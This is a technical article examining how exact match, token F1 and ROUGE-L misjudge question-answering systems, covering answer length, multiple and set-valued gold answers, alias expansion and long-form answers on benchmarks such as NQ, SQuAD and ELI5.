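| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

The examples raised InstructGPT's exact match by 21.3 points but its accuracy as judged by people by only 4.4, so most of the apparent gain came from a change in format. The 4.4 points amount to 13 questions, which could be luck.

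Annotators judged InstructGPT without examples and R2-D2 equally accurate, but their exact match scores differed by 40 points. InstructGPT with examples ranked second from last by exact match, although people ranked it first.

Exact match agreed so weakly with people on how to rank the systems mainly because of the two versions of InstructGPT. It ordered 24 pairs of systems the opposite way to the annotators, and 17 of those pairs include at least one version of InstructGPT. Removing both versions raises Kendall's tau from 0.23 to about 0.66, based on the published scores. Exact match ranked systems tolerably when they all answered in the benchmark's own style, but not when the comparison included a system with a different style.

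Length was not the only cause of the mismatches. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected:

- In 50.3% of cases the answer meant the same as a gold answer. This group includes small additions or omissions, such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens" (11.4% of all cases), sentences that contain the gold answer (10.1%), and different forms of a name, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" (9.3%).
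- In 20.6% the question called for a list or had many possible answers, and the gold answers covered only some of them.
- In 15.0% the answer was more or less specific than the gold answer, such as "July 4, 1960" for "1960".
- About 14% came from ambiguous questions or mistaken gold answers. One gold answer named the K'iche' as Mexico's largest ethnic group, where the right answer is Mestizos.

Small additions and whole sentences make up 21.5% of the rejected answers, and in these the problem is clearly length. Length also plays a part in some of the others, since a full date is longer than a year. But these shares count distinct answers from all 12 systems, most of which wrote briefly. A model that always replies in sentences would have far more answers rejected because of length.

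### Have newer models outgrown the problem?

Later measurements show the same pattern. *The Illusion of Progress* tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on questions from three benchmarks, once without examples and once with five examples of short answers. It scored the replies with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and with an LLM judge, a language model that labels each reply correct or incorrect given the question and the gold answer. The figures are the percentages of replies that each method accepted.

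| Benchmark | Model | ROUGE-L, no examples | ROUGE-L, five examples | Judge, no examples | Judge, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Mistral | 7.8 | 20.9 | 39.0 | 35.8 |
| NQ-Open | Llama | 24.2 | 28.1 | 43.2 | 29.2 |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 5.8 | 16.0 | 25.3 | 22.6 |
| SQuAD | Llama | 20.2 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 18.3 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 29.0 | 53.8 | 64.8 | 69.7 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 58.8 | 63.7 | 71.1 | 69.4 |

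ROUGE-L accuracy rose in all six rows, while judged accuracy fell in five. On NQ-Open, examples nearly tripled Mistral's ROUGE-L accuracy even though the judge accepted slightly fewer of its answers. A researcher who saw only the ROUGE-L scores would conclude that examples make these models more knowledgeable.

Part of the fall in judged accuracy comes from refusals rather than answer length. With examples in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, up from 139, and the judge counted refusals as errors. That increase of 15 percentage points is enough to explain all of Llama's 14-point drop there. Mistral's refusals hardly changed.

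Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, found an even wider swing on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long personal conversations. They gave the same model (GPT-4o mini) the entire conversation each time and changed only the answering instructions. Average token F1 was 18.7% with one published prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers. They give the example of "The country is Sweden", which scores 0.40 against the gold answer "Sweden". They attribute the 34-point swing entirely to wordiness, which is plausible, but they compared the prompts only on F1, so some answers may also have changed in substance. The swing is larger than most gaps that researchers report between different systems, so comparing systems by F1 means little unless they had the same instructions.

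The problem persists with stronger models. Choi and colleagues compared several metrics with human annotations of answers from eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On questions with one definite answer, ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.357 with the human score. That score averaged completeness, concision and support from the retrieved documents, so it measured more than correctness, and like ROUGE-L, it penalized irrelevant claims. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared exact match and token F1 with three LLM judges on answers from eight models to questions whose gold answers are spans of text. Both metrics agreed with people less than the weakest of the three judges, Mistral 7B, did.

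Some researchers report token F1 and ROUGE-L alongside exact match to show that an improvement goes beyond format. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a method of improving models that answer questions about images. It describes the two added scores as less sensitive to minor differences in form, and treats gains on them as a sign that the answers' content improved. They are less sensitive, since adding one word to a five-word gold answer lowers ROUGE-L by 0.09 and exact match by a full point. But all three scores rise when answers move closer to the gold answer's length. InstructGPT's token F1 rose from 27.5 to 50.5 when it was given examples, with little change in how often it was right. Agreement among lexical metrics is therefore weak evidence that a gain isn't mostly format.

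### Longer answers are also wrong more often

Some low scores for long answers are fair. *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers tended to be longer and more variable in length than right ones, even when the LLM judge labelled them. The paper suggests that a model that has made one false statement adds more text to keep its answer coherent, and that early mistakes lead to further ones.

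In the study, wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, and ROUGE-L exaggerated this tendency for Mistral. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer from Mistral's replies to the prompt with examples, the wrong one was longer about 69% of the time when the judge decided which was right, and about 87% of the time when ROUGE-L did. These figures are averages over the three benchmarks, and chance would give 50%. For Llama, the corresponding figures were 67% and 69%, so ROUGE-L exaggerated the tendency very little. The likely reason is that Llama followed the examples more closely and gave short answers, whether right or wrong.

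Kamalloo and colleagues also noticed that InstructGPT, when given no examples, tended to write long statements with supplementary information. People rejected 86 of its answers, and 47 of those contained material that the researchers could not trace to any source. Extra sentences give a model more chances to be wrong, but ROUGE-L lowers the score for them just as much when they are true.

A model can also get a fact right in a short answer and wrong in a long one. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested this on 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They prepared five factual questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics. Each model answered the five questions separately, then answered one long query asking for all five facts. An LLM judge compared each fact with the gold answer by meaning,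 so wording and length did not directly affect the verdict. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

For nearly every model, 73 to 78% of facts got the same verdict in the short and long answers, but every model had more facts wrong in both than right in both. When the verdict changed, it was usually from right in the short answer to wrong in the long one. Accuracy in the long answers also fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

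Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also report a momentum effect. After four correct facts in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. They interpret this as correct facts making later facts in the same answer more likely to be correct. Differences in how well the model knows each topic could explain at least some of the effect more simply. Half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, and a model will produce runs of correct facts on any topic it knows well.

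These long queries show that evaluators can't assume a model's accuracy on short questions carries over to its longer answers, which limits what they can gain by forcing every answer to be short. Because the queries asked for more information rather than for one fact in a longer sentence, they don't show that "published in 1813" is less reliable than "1813".

### Can evaluators remove the effect of length?

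The simplest remedy is to ask for short answers. This treats all systems alike if they all comply, but many don't. Both prompts in *The Illusion of Progress* told the model to answer "as briefly as possible", and the models frequently ignored this. A benchmark that relies on such an instruction therefore partly measures how well models follow it. With the instruction but no examples, Mistral's ROUGE-L accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8%. Adding examples to the prompt worked better, though it also made Llama refuse more often.

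A strict limit on length can also change what the model answers, especially when the answer is a name. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree, a colour, a painter and so on in a single word, then repeated the questions without the limit. Most favourites stayed the same. Oak, for example, was the answer 94% of the time with the limit and 95% without it. But when asked for a painter, the models answered Picasso 59% of the time under the limit, while free replies most often began with Vincent van Gogh. Names that people usually write as one word may have an advantage under the limit. None of these questions has a right answer, so the survey doesn't show that short limits cause errors.

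The survey also shows why limiting answer length can be useful. In a pilot with free-form answers, ERNIE 4.5 looked like the most unusual model, but the difference was in its wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, it gave more conventional answers than most models did.

Another remedy is to let the model write as it likes and extract the answer before scoring. A rule can do this reliably if the reply ends in a fixed form, such as "Answer: 1813". Extraction is harder from ordinary prose, where a sentence may contain several dates and only one answers the question. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a multilingual model, compared rule-based extraction and an LLM judge with 1,200 human verdicts on replies from three models, and presents the comparison as its reason for relying on the judge. The correct answers in that test were option letters or numbers, which are the easiest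 kind to extract, so free-form answers should be harder.

An evaluator can also write each gold answer as a search pattern that covers several phrasings, instead of extracting the answer. Kamalloo and colleagues tried this on a set of 444 questions from 2002. The patterns ranked the systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. They still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, compared with 24 points for exact match on NQ-Open, though the two sets of questions differ.

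### Scoring recall alone

The last remedy is to score answers by ROUGE-L recall alone. Recall is LCS/*m*, which does not depend on the candidate's length, so the sentence about Jane Austen gets 1 instead of 0.15. Giving recall only a little more weight would not be enough, since the sentence still gets 0.18 with β = 1.2, the setting in Vedantam's program.

Santilli and colleagues found that recall with a threshold of 1, which requires every word of the gold answer to appear in order, agreed with human judgments better than the other lexical metrics they tested. Only the LLM judges and AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text supports another, did better. Recall was also much less sensitive to the threshold than balanced ROUGE-L, and it is an improvement on that metric when gold answers are short and systems give long answers.

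But using recall lowers the score of a short correct answer when the gold answer is long. "Paris" scores 1/6, or 0.17, against "The capital of France is Paris", down from 0.29 with F1. Recall also still penalizes correct answers that differ from the gold answer in wording or order. In the pizza example, the false answer still scores higher than the long correct one, 6/7 to 4/7.

Recall also creates a problem because it doesn't penalize extra words. A system can guess "1811, 1812, 1813, 1814 or 1815" as the publication year of *Pride and Prejudice* and score 1. Santilli and colleagues warn that models could exploit recall by giving several wrong answers alongside the right one. Balanced ROUGE-L gives the list of years 2 · 1/(6 + 1) = 0.29, which fails at a threshold of 0.3. But it gives the same score to "The novel was published in 1813", because both replies have six words, including "1813".

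## How much do additional gold answers help?

When a program keeps only a candidate's best match, adding a gold answer can raise the candidate's score but never lower it. If a candidate scores 0.4 against the closest of three gold answers, a fourth changes the result only if the candidate scores above 0.4 against it. Wrong candidates can gain as well as right ones, so a higher average doesn't show that the scoring has become more accurate. Accuracy depends on whether right candidates gained more than wrong ones.

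In the pizza example, the correct reply "No slicer turned up in the kitchen" scored 0.17. Suppose the benchmark adds a fourth gold answer, "no cutter turned up in the kitchen". The reply now shares six of its seven words with a gold answer, in the same order, so its ROUGE-L rises to 6/7, or 0.86. But the false reply "A cutter turned up in the kitchen" also shares six of its seven words with the new gold answer, in the same order, so its score rises from 0.17 to 0.86 as well.

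Exact match avoids the second problem because a new gold answer adds credit only for replies that are identical to it after normalisation. The slicer reply still scores 0 for the same reason.

### Two gold answers that say the same thing

The number of gold answers matters less than how much they differ. In the NarrativeQA example where "two men" scored 0 despite being right, the question was who comes to pick up a package. The gold answers were "drug dealers" and "the drug dealer". The second didn't help because it is just the first in the singular, with an article added.

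A third gold answer, "two men", would fix this case, but someone would have to anticipate it. It would also give "two policemen" a ROUGE-L score of 0.5. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to metrics that don't use the passage, which is the only text that identifies the men as dealers.

Additional gold answers help more when systems and annotators copy from the same passage. For *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected 23,260 human ratings of SQuAD answers and also used them to train a scorer called BEM. Raters compared each candidate answer with a gold answer it did not match exactly, and judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. Two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time.

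The table compares token F1 with the human verdict for three systems, in percent. Questions had three gold answers on average and at most six.

| System | F1, one gold answer | F1, all gold answers | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 73.31 | 80.79 | 83.25 |
| XLNet | 86.63 | 94.15 | 96.67 |
| Luke | 87.30 | 94.99 | 96.76 |

Using all the gold answers closed 75 to 81% of the gap between F1 and the human verdict. Exact match remained 7 to 12 points too low even with all of them.

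The additional gold answers helped less with comparing systems. All three systems gained between 7.5 and 7.7 points, so their order and the distances between them hardly changed. XLNet and Luke were 0.84 points apart on F1 with all the gold answers, but only 0.09 apart when people judged them. The averages may also agree partly by luck, because F1's partial credit for wrong answers offsets some of the credit that right answers lose. These systems are also long outdated, and they copied short spans, which leaves far fewer ways to word a right answer than free-form writing does.

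### Answers that improve on the gold answer

Bulian and colleagues did not ask their raters how similar two answers were. They asked whether the candidate could take the gold answer's place. Under their definition it can if, given the question and the passage, it meets two conditions:

- it contains at least the same relevant information as the gold answer;
- it adds nothing misleading and no excess of superfluous detail.

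One answer can be an acceptable replacement for another without the reverse being true. One SQuAD question asks what is typical of the weather in Southern California besides many sunny days. The gold answer is "infrequent rain", and the candidate "rain" is not an acceptable replacement because it omits "infrequent". If "rain" were the gold answer, "infrequent rain" would be an improvement. Token F1 and balanced ROUGE-L are symmetric, so they give 0.67 in both cases, and any threshold accepts both replacements or rejects both.

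Recall alone is asymmetric. It gives "rain" 0.5 against the gold answer "infrequent rain", but gives "infrequent rain" 1 against "rain". It captures only the first condition, because it doesn't penalise additions, and it ignores the question. For a question about what types of teachers are retiring the most, raters accepted "secondary school" in place of "secondary school teachers" because the question already supplies "teachers". Recall would deduct a third for omitting that word.

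The maximum rule makes this worse, because a system only has to match the vaguest gold answer. If one annotator writes "infrequent rain" and another writes "rain", a system that replies "rain" gets full marks, even on exact match.

### Why-questions and medical advice

Why-questions have many more valid answers than questions about names or dates. *TellMeWhy* (Lal, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) contains 30,519 why-questions about short stories, including the one about Cam's pizza. Three people answered each question. Their answers averaged 7.59 words and had an average overlap of 26.12%. Only 150 questions had three answers that all overlapped by more than 90%. Other annotators checked the answers to 464 of the questions and judged over 95% of those answers valid, so the differences were not a sign of carelessness.

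The researchers then tested whether more gold answers made automatic scores more trustworthy. People rated the validity of answers from two trained models on a five-point scale. For each question, the researchers randomly picked one, two or three of the human answers as references, then measured the Spearman correlation between the automatic scores and the ratings. The correlation rose only slightly with more references. It remained weak for metrics that compare meanings using a language model's internal representations, and was even weaker for lexical metrics.

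This may be because valid answers overlap so little. If three of them share about a quarter of their words, a fourth probably won't closely resemble any of them.

Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *MORQA*, found similar variety in doctors' answers to patients' questions about wounds. They scored one of three gold answers against the other two, then scored GPT-4o's answers against all three.

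| Answers | Language | ROUGE-L | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | English | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | English | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Doctors | Chinese | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | Chinese | 0.50 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o scored higher than the doctors on ROUGE-L in both languages, but lower in the human ratings. The ROUGE-L comparison is slightly unfair to the doctors, because GPT-4o's answers could match any of three gold answers, while theirs could match only two. That could account for the small difference in English, though probably not for the one in Chinese. NarrativeQA's estimate of human performance has the same flaw, because it scores one gold answer against the other, while a system's answer can match either.

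Yim and colleagues also varied how many gold answers they showed to LLM judges. These judges read all the gold answers at once instead of taking the maximum score across them. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings on questions about skin conditions and about wounds.

| Questions | Judge | No gold answer | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | GPT-4o | 0.184 | 0.422 | 0.390 | 0.380 |
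| Skin | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.138 | 0.443 | 0.458 | 0.414 |
| Wounds | GPT-4o | 0.242 | 0.316 | 0.354 | 0.383 |
| Wounds | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.193 | 0.248 | 0.293 | 0.371 |

Every additional gold answer helped on wounds. On skin conditions, the first one helped a lot, but both judges did worse with three than with one. The researchers suggest this is because the gold answers for skin questions vary too much, sometimes with several different answers to the same question.

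### Generating gold answers automatically

Writing more gold answers by hand is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to generate them. Names are the easiest case because databases already list their variants. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) looked up gold answers in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added every alias they found. For TriviaQA, they used aliases that its creators had taken from Wikipedia. "Timothy Donald Cook" gained the variant "Tim Cook", which exact match had rejected.

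| Benchmark | Gold answers per question, before | After | Exact match, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.74 | 13.04 | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| TriviaQA | 1.00 | 14.03 | 49.9 | 54.7 |
| SQuAD | 1.00 | 5.60 | 18.9 | 19.6 |

Adding gold answers cannot lower a score, and Si and colleagues point out that accepting every string would make it perfect. They therefore read 50 newly accepted answers from each benchmark and found 48, 50 and 47 correct, in the order of the table, so nearly all of the gain came from correct answers.

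The aliases were less reliable than this suggests. When the researchers used them to find additional training passages for SQuAD, 16 of 50 sampled examples were wrong. In one error, "France" served as an alias of "Paris" for a question asking which city in France a torch relay started in. Under exact match, a bad alias does harm only when a system gives exactly that answer. It would do more harm under ROUGE-L, because it can also raise the score of any answer that resembles it.

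Adding gold answers recovers only a small share of the correct answers that exact match misses. Giving Natural Questions more than seven times as many gold answers raised exact match by only 1.5 points. Different forms of a name accounted for less than a tenth of the wrongly rejected answers that Kamalloo and colleagues sorted, so exact match would still reject most of those answers even with a complete list of aliases.

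*CFMatch* (2024) later offered an optional step that adds aliases for the candidate answer as well as the gold answer. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, instead make the model choose from a list with one standard name for each possible answer, so there are no variants to match. This raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 70B from 32.3% to 46.0% on their general-knowledge questions. They attribute the gain to knowledge that ordinary scoring had missed, but some of it may come from the list itself, which rules out some wrong answers in advance because it contains only things that answer the same type of question.

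Many questions still have a single gold answer. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) reports that only 4.57% of its 169,615 training questions, from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, list more than one. The training rewards exact matches, so a model gets no reward on the other questions if it gives the right answer under a different name from the gold answer.

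For answers that aren't names, a language model can paraphrase the gold answer. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had a model rewrite each reference in ten ways and kept the score from the best match. On benchmarks for translation, summarisation and image captions, these scores agreed better with human judgments. A second model classified 94.6% of the rewrites as suitable. At ten rewrites per reference, that leaves about one unsuitable rewrite for every two references, and any of them can be the best match that sets the score. One of the ten instructions was to change the tense, which could turn a true answer into a false one.

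Earlier studies of translation reported less benefit from additional references. They mostly used BLEU, which can combine word sequences from different references. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found only limited gains even from five human paraphrases per reference, written to differ as much as possible. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) found that scoring with several references did not improve BLEU's agreement with human judgments of high-quality translations. Paraphrasing also can't supply different content. For example, a paraphraser would have to read the passage to know that "two men" could replace "drug dealers".

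### Gold answers that must all be given

The maximum rule treats gold answers as alternatives, any one of which is enough, but for some questions they are parts of one answer. El Hamdani and colleagues give the example of a question about which teams Lionel Messi has played for, with four gold answers: "Argentina national football team", "Inter Miami", "FC Barcelona" and "Paris Saint-Germain FC". A scoring program can't determine from the list alone whether its entries are alternatives or parts of one answer.

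For required answers, El Hamdani and colleagues compare sets. Precision is the share of the system's items that are in the gold set, recall is the share of gold items that the system gave, and F1 is again their harmonic mean. The table applies both methods to three constructed replies. The last reply lists the four teams exactly as above, in eleven words, counting "Saint-Germain" as one.

| Reply | Exact match, best gold answer | ROUGE-L, best gold answer | F1 over the set |
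|---|---|---|---|
| Inter Miami | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Inter Miami and Real Madrid | 0 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| All four teams | 0 | 0.53 | 1 |

The maximum rule gives full marks to a reply that names only one of the four teams. It also scores the complete list below a reply that names one correct team and one team Messi never played for, because it counts the other three correct teams as surplus words.

A system's score can differ greatly depending on whether it must return any one gold answer or exactly the full set. *Integrating Subgraph-aware Relation and DirectionReasoning for Question Answering* (2021) tested a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. On questions that require three steps through the graph, the system's top answer was in the gold set 85.6% of the time, but it returned exactly the full set only 27.5% of the time.

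The ranking of systems can also change depending on whether the metric counts any one gold answer or scores the whole set. In a comparison in *RouterKGQA* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), GCR gave at least one gold answer on 91.68% of questions in the WebQSP benchmark, against 86.33% for ChatKBQA. But ChatKBQA had the higher F1 over the full set of gold answers, 82.13 to 75.27. The absolute figures deserve little trust, because *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports that only 52 of 100 sampled WebQSP gold answers were correct.

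Mistakes in the gold answers also distort scores more when a system must give all the answers than when any one will do. A wrong alternative affects a score only if the system's answer resembles it, but a wrong item in a required set lowers the recall of every system that correctly leaves it out. A missing item lowers the precision of every system that correctly includes it. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) found a significant number of both kinds of error in its benchmark, and the gold answers were rechecked by hand before it reported results.

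Many questions need both rules at once. *QAMPARI* (2022), a benchmark of questions with many answers, requires the whole set but accepts any alias for each item. The scoring program must also decide which predicted item corresponds to which gold item. According to *How Many Answers Should I Give?* (2023), the official scoring of MultiSpanQA gives partial credit by finding the best match for each predicted item and, separately, for each gold item. One vague prediction can therefore be the best match for several gold items.

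*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) prevents this by pairing predicted and gold items one to one. It compares every predicted item with every gold item using ROUGE-1 and chooses the pairing with the highest total overlap. Word overlap is used only to select the pairs, and an LLM judge then decides whether each pair matches. Unpaired predictions count as wrong.

An LLM judge's prompt also needs to state which kind of gold-answer list it contains. The judge instructions in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) state that "each listed acceptable answer counts as a full answer".

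An alternative gold answer can itself be a set of facts. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, used a language model to write other interpretations of 100 questions about patients' records, along with an answer to each, and had physicians check them. At least one of the other interpretations was valid for 87 of the questions. An LLM judge measured the share of a reference's facts that each system's answer contained. Using the best-matching reference instead of the original raised this share by 0.12 on average, a relative gain of 31.4%.

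Cahoon and colleagues conclude that scoring against a single reference underestimates the systems' performance. However, some of the rise from adding references is automatic, because each answer keeps its highest score across all references, which they call the most optimistic scenario. The best and worst systems kept their ranks when references were added, but one configuration of the model Kimi moved from tenth to fourth.

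### Maximum or average?

Even when the gold answers are true alternatives, evaluators can average the scores over all questions separately for the first gold answer, the second and so on, and keep the highest average, instead of using the maximum per question or the plain average. Lal and colleagues did this with BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings.

Suppose a system gets these scores on two questions:

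| | First gold answer | Second gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Question B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Taking the maximum for each question gives (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8, and the plain average is 0.5. Scores average 0.6 against the first gold answers and 0.4 against the second, so the maximum over the whole collection is 0.6. The collection-level maximum is never lower than the plain average or higher than the per-question result.

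The maximum over the collection depends on the order of the gold answers. Swapping question B's two gold answers in the file changes the averages to 0.8 and 0.2 and raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8, though no answer has changed. This method would make sense if one person wrote all the first gold answers and another wrote all the second, since it would then pick the person whose answers are most like the system's. But the order of crowdsourced answers is usually arbitrary.

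The plain average doesn't depend on the order, and a single stray gold answer can't raise a wrong candidate's score as much. But it penalises a candidate for differing from gold answers that also differ from one another. If we use TellMeWhy's 26% overlap as a rough score against each of the other two answers, a system that copied one of the three human answers word for word would average about (1 + 0.26 + 0.26)/3 = 0.51.

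Yim and colleagues compared the maximum score per question with the average score for BERTScore and BLEURT on five sets of medical questions. The maximum agreed better with human ratings in five of the ten comparisons and the average in four, with one tie. No difference in correlation exceeded 0.06. They did not run this comparison for ROUGE-L.

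## What does ROUGE-L measure when answers run to a paragraph?

Some questions need a paragraph, and two good paragraphs on the same question may have few words in common. Suppose the question is what causes traffic jams and the gold answer is "There are more cars on the road than it can carry, so everyone has to slow down". Another correct reply is "One driver brakes, the next brakes harder, and the wave travels backwards". The only word they share is "the", so the reply's ROUGE-L score is 2/29, or 7 out of 100. The sentence "There are more fish in the sea than it can feed, so some of them have to starve" has nothing to do with traffic, but it scores 18/35, or 51, because nine of its words match the gold answer in order.

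That example is contrived, but common words also account for much of the overlap between real paragraphs. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) found that 40.2% of the words in human-written answers also occur in randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraphs. The share fell to 15.1% when they counted only nouns, names and numbers that were not already in the question.

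Those answers came from ELI5, a benchmark of about 272,000 questions and replies from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". One question is how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. Xu, Li and Choi (2022), in *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, had annotators label the purpose of each sentence in a sample of ELI5 answers. About 42% of the sentences did something other than answer the question, such as give an example, add background or comment on other replies. An answer can be just as correct with a different example, but its ROUGE-L score will fall if the new example shares fewer words with the gold answer.

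Human answers to the same ELI5 question resemble one another very little. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) found an average ROUGE-L of only 16.9 between two such answers. Krishna and colleagues suggest this is partly because Reddit users can read earlier replies and may want to add a different view. Even so, *LFQA-E* (2024) reports that ROUGE has been widely adopted for scoring long answers.

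### Testing the metric with trivial answers

A simple way to test a metric is to score text that plainly doesn't answer the question. If this trivial baseline does about as well as real systems, a system's score is poor evidence that it answers questions. Krishna and colleagues ran this test on ELI5, which has about 12 gold answers per question and uses the maximum rule. They also built a system that wrote answers from retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, and it topped the public leaderboard in April 2021. Two earlier systems, RAG and BART + DPR, also retrieved documents. The scores are for the validation questions, whose gold answers are public.

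| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Random answer from the training data | 16.2 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| RAG | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Best-matching human answer | 26.2 |

Copying the question beat both earlier systems. The copy contains the names and topic words that a gold answer is likely to repeat, so ROUGE-L gives credit for words that were already in the question. On the separate test questions, the copy scored 16.9, above RAG's 14.1 but slightly below BART + DPR's 17.4.

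The random training answer has the style of an ELI5 answer but is about something else. It matched RAG's score and scored two-thirds as high as the leading system. An entirely off-topic answer can therefore get a ROUGE-L of 16 on this benchmark.

The longest human answer scored 3.2 points below the leading system, even though human answers should provide an upper bound. As in the comparison of doctors with GPT-4o, the human answer had one fewer gold answer to match. The best-matching human answer scored higher than the system, but choosing it requires knowing the scores first.

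Krishna and colleagues then showed people the system's answer and the longest human answer in random order. The system's answers had scored higher on ROUGE-L, but people judged that the human answer responded better to the question in 68% of 203 ratings and the system's in 14%, with ties in the rest.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, later checked individual pairs from the same human study. In 419 comparisons of a human answer with a model's, the answer that people preferred had the higher ROUGE score only 43% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, and always choosing the longer answer gave 61%.

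### Replacing the documents with random ones

In another control, Krishna and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with random Wikipedia paragraphs when the system wrote its answers. ROUGE-L fell only slightly, from 24.42 to 24.20.

People hardly noticed the change either. They preferred the answers written from retrieved documents 40% of the time and those written from random ones 33% of the time. With a setting that made the system's wording more varied, they slightly preferred the answers written from random documents, 37% to 31%. The two sets of answers were probably about equally good, as their similar ROUGE-L scores suggested. The control shows that the system made little use of its documents, so its high score wasn't evidence that retrieval helped.

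The leaderboard's combined score would not have revealed this either. It set ROUGE-L to 0 if annotators had not marked the top retrieved document as relevant, and otherwise left it unchanged. A system could therefore retrieve a relevant document, ignore it when writing the answer and still keep its ROUGE-L score.

The system could answer without documents partly because its training data contained similar questions. Human annotators found that at least 81% of 300 sampled validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data. Copying the longest answer from the seven most similar training questions gave a ROUGE-L of 21.1, also higher than the scores of RAG and BART + DPR.

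### Why longer answers gained on ELI5

Long answers often lose points when the gold answer is a name or a year, but they gained points on ELI5. Krishna and colleagues cut their system's answers to a fraction of their length and rescored them. They also repeated each shortened answer until it reached the original length. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Average length after cutting | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L when repeated to full length |
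|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 149 | 24.2 | 24.3 |
| 187 (uncut) | 24.4 | 24.4 |

Adding words to a candidate answer raises its ROUGE-L score if the share of them that lengthen the longest common subsequence with the gold answer is more than half the current score. At a score of 24 out of 100, that means more than 12% of the added words. Once a candidate answer contains a one-word gold answer such as "1813", there is nothing left to match, but a gold answer of a hundred words still has many unmatched words such as "the", "is" and "because".

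Repetition helped little, so most of the gain came from new words. Length also doesn't fully explain why the system beat its rivals. Krishna and colleagues did not have the rivals' answers, but answers from a public demonstration of a similar BART model averaged 59 words. Their own answers still scored 22.2 when cut to 56 tokens, well above BART + DPR's 18.5.

Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, found the opposite on three other benchmarks. They sorted answers from seven language models into five groups by length, and ROUGE-L fell as the answers got longer, probably partly because the gold answers were shorter. Stelmakh and colleagues give an average gold answer length of 103.0 words for ELI5 and 64.8 for ASQA, one of the three benchmarks. The average for ANTIQUE, another of the three, is 47.75 (Hashemi and Zamani, 2019, *ANTIQUE*).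 A 150-word answer is more than twice as long as a typical gold answer in either benchmark, so many of its words have nothing to match. Xian and colleagues don't report gold answer lengths for the third benchmark, WikiEval, so this explanation is untested there.

In a comparison on ASQA, longer passages scored lower on ROUGE-L even though they contained more of the facts that the benchmark asks for. Stelmakh and colleagues scored Wikipedia passages from two search systems as if they were answers. One system's passages averaged 100 words, scored 33.8 and contained 30.1% of the facts. The other's averaged 197 words, scored 30.5 and contained 45.0%.

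Average gold answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the scores of Krishna and colleagues' answers kept rising slightly as the answers grew well past ELI5's average of 103 words. With a dozen gold answers, a long candidate is more likely to match a long one. Extra words also raise a score more easily when it is low, as scores on ELI5 are. On ASQA, where the best system scored 43.0, at least 21.5% of added words would have to lengthen the LCS for the score to rise.

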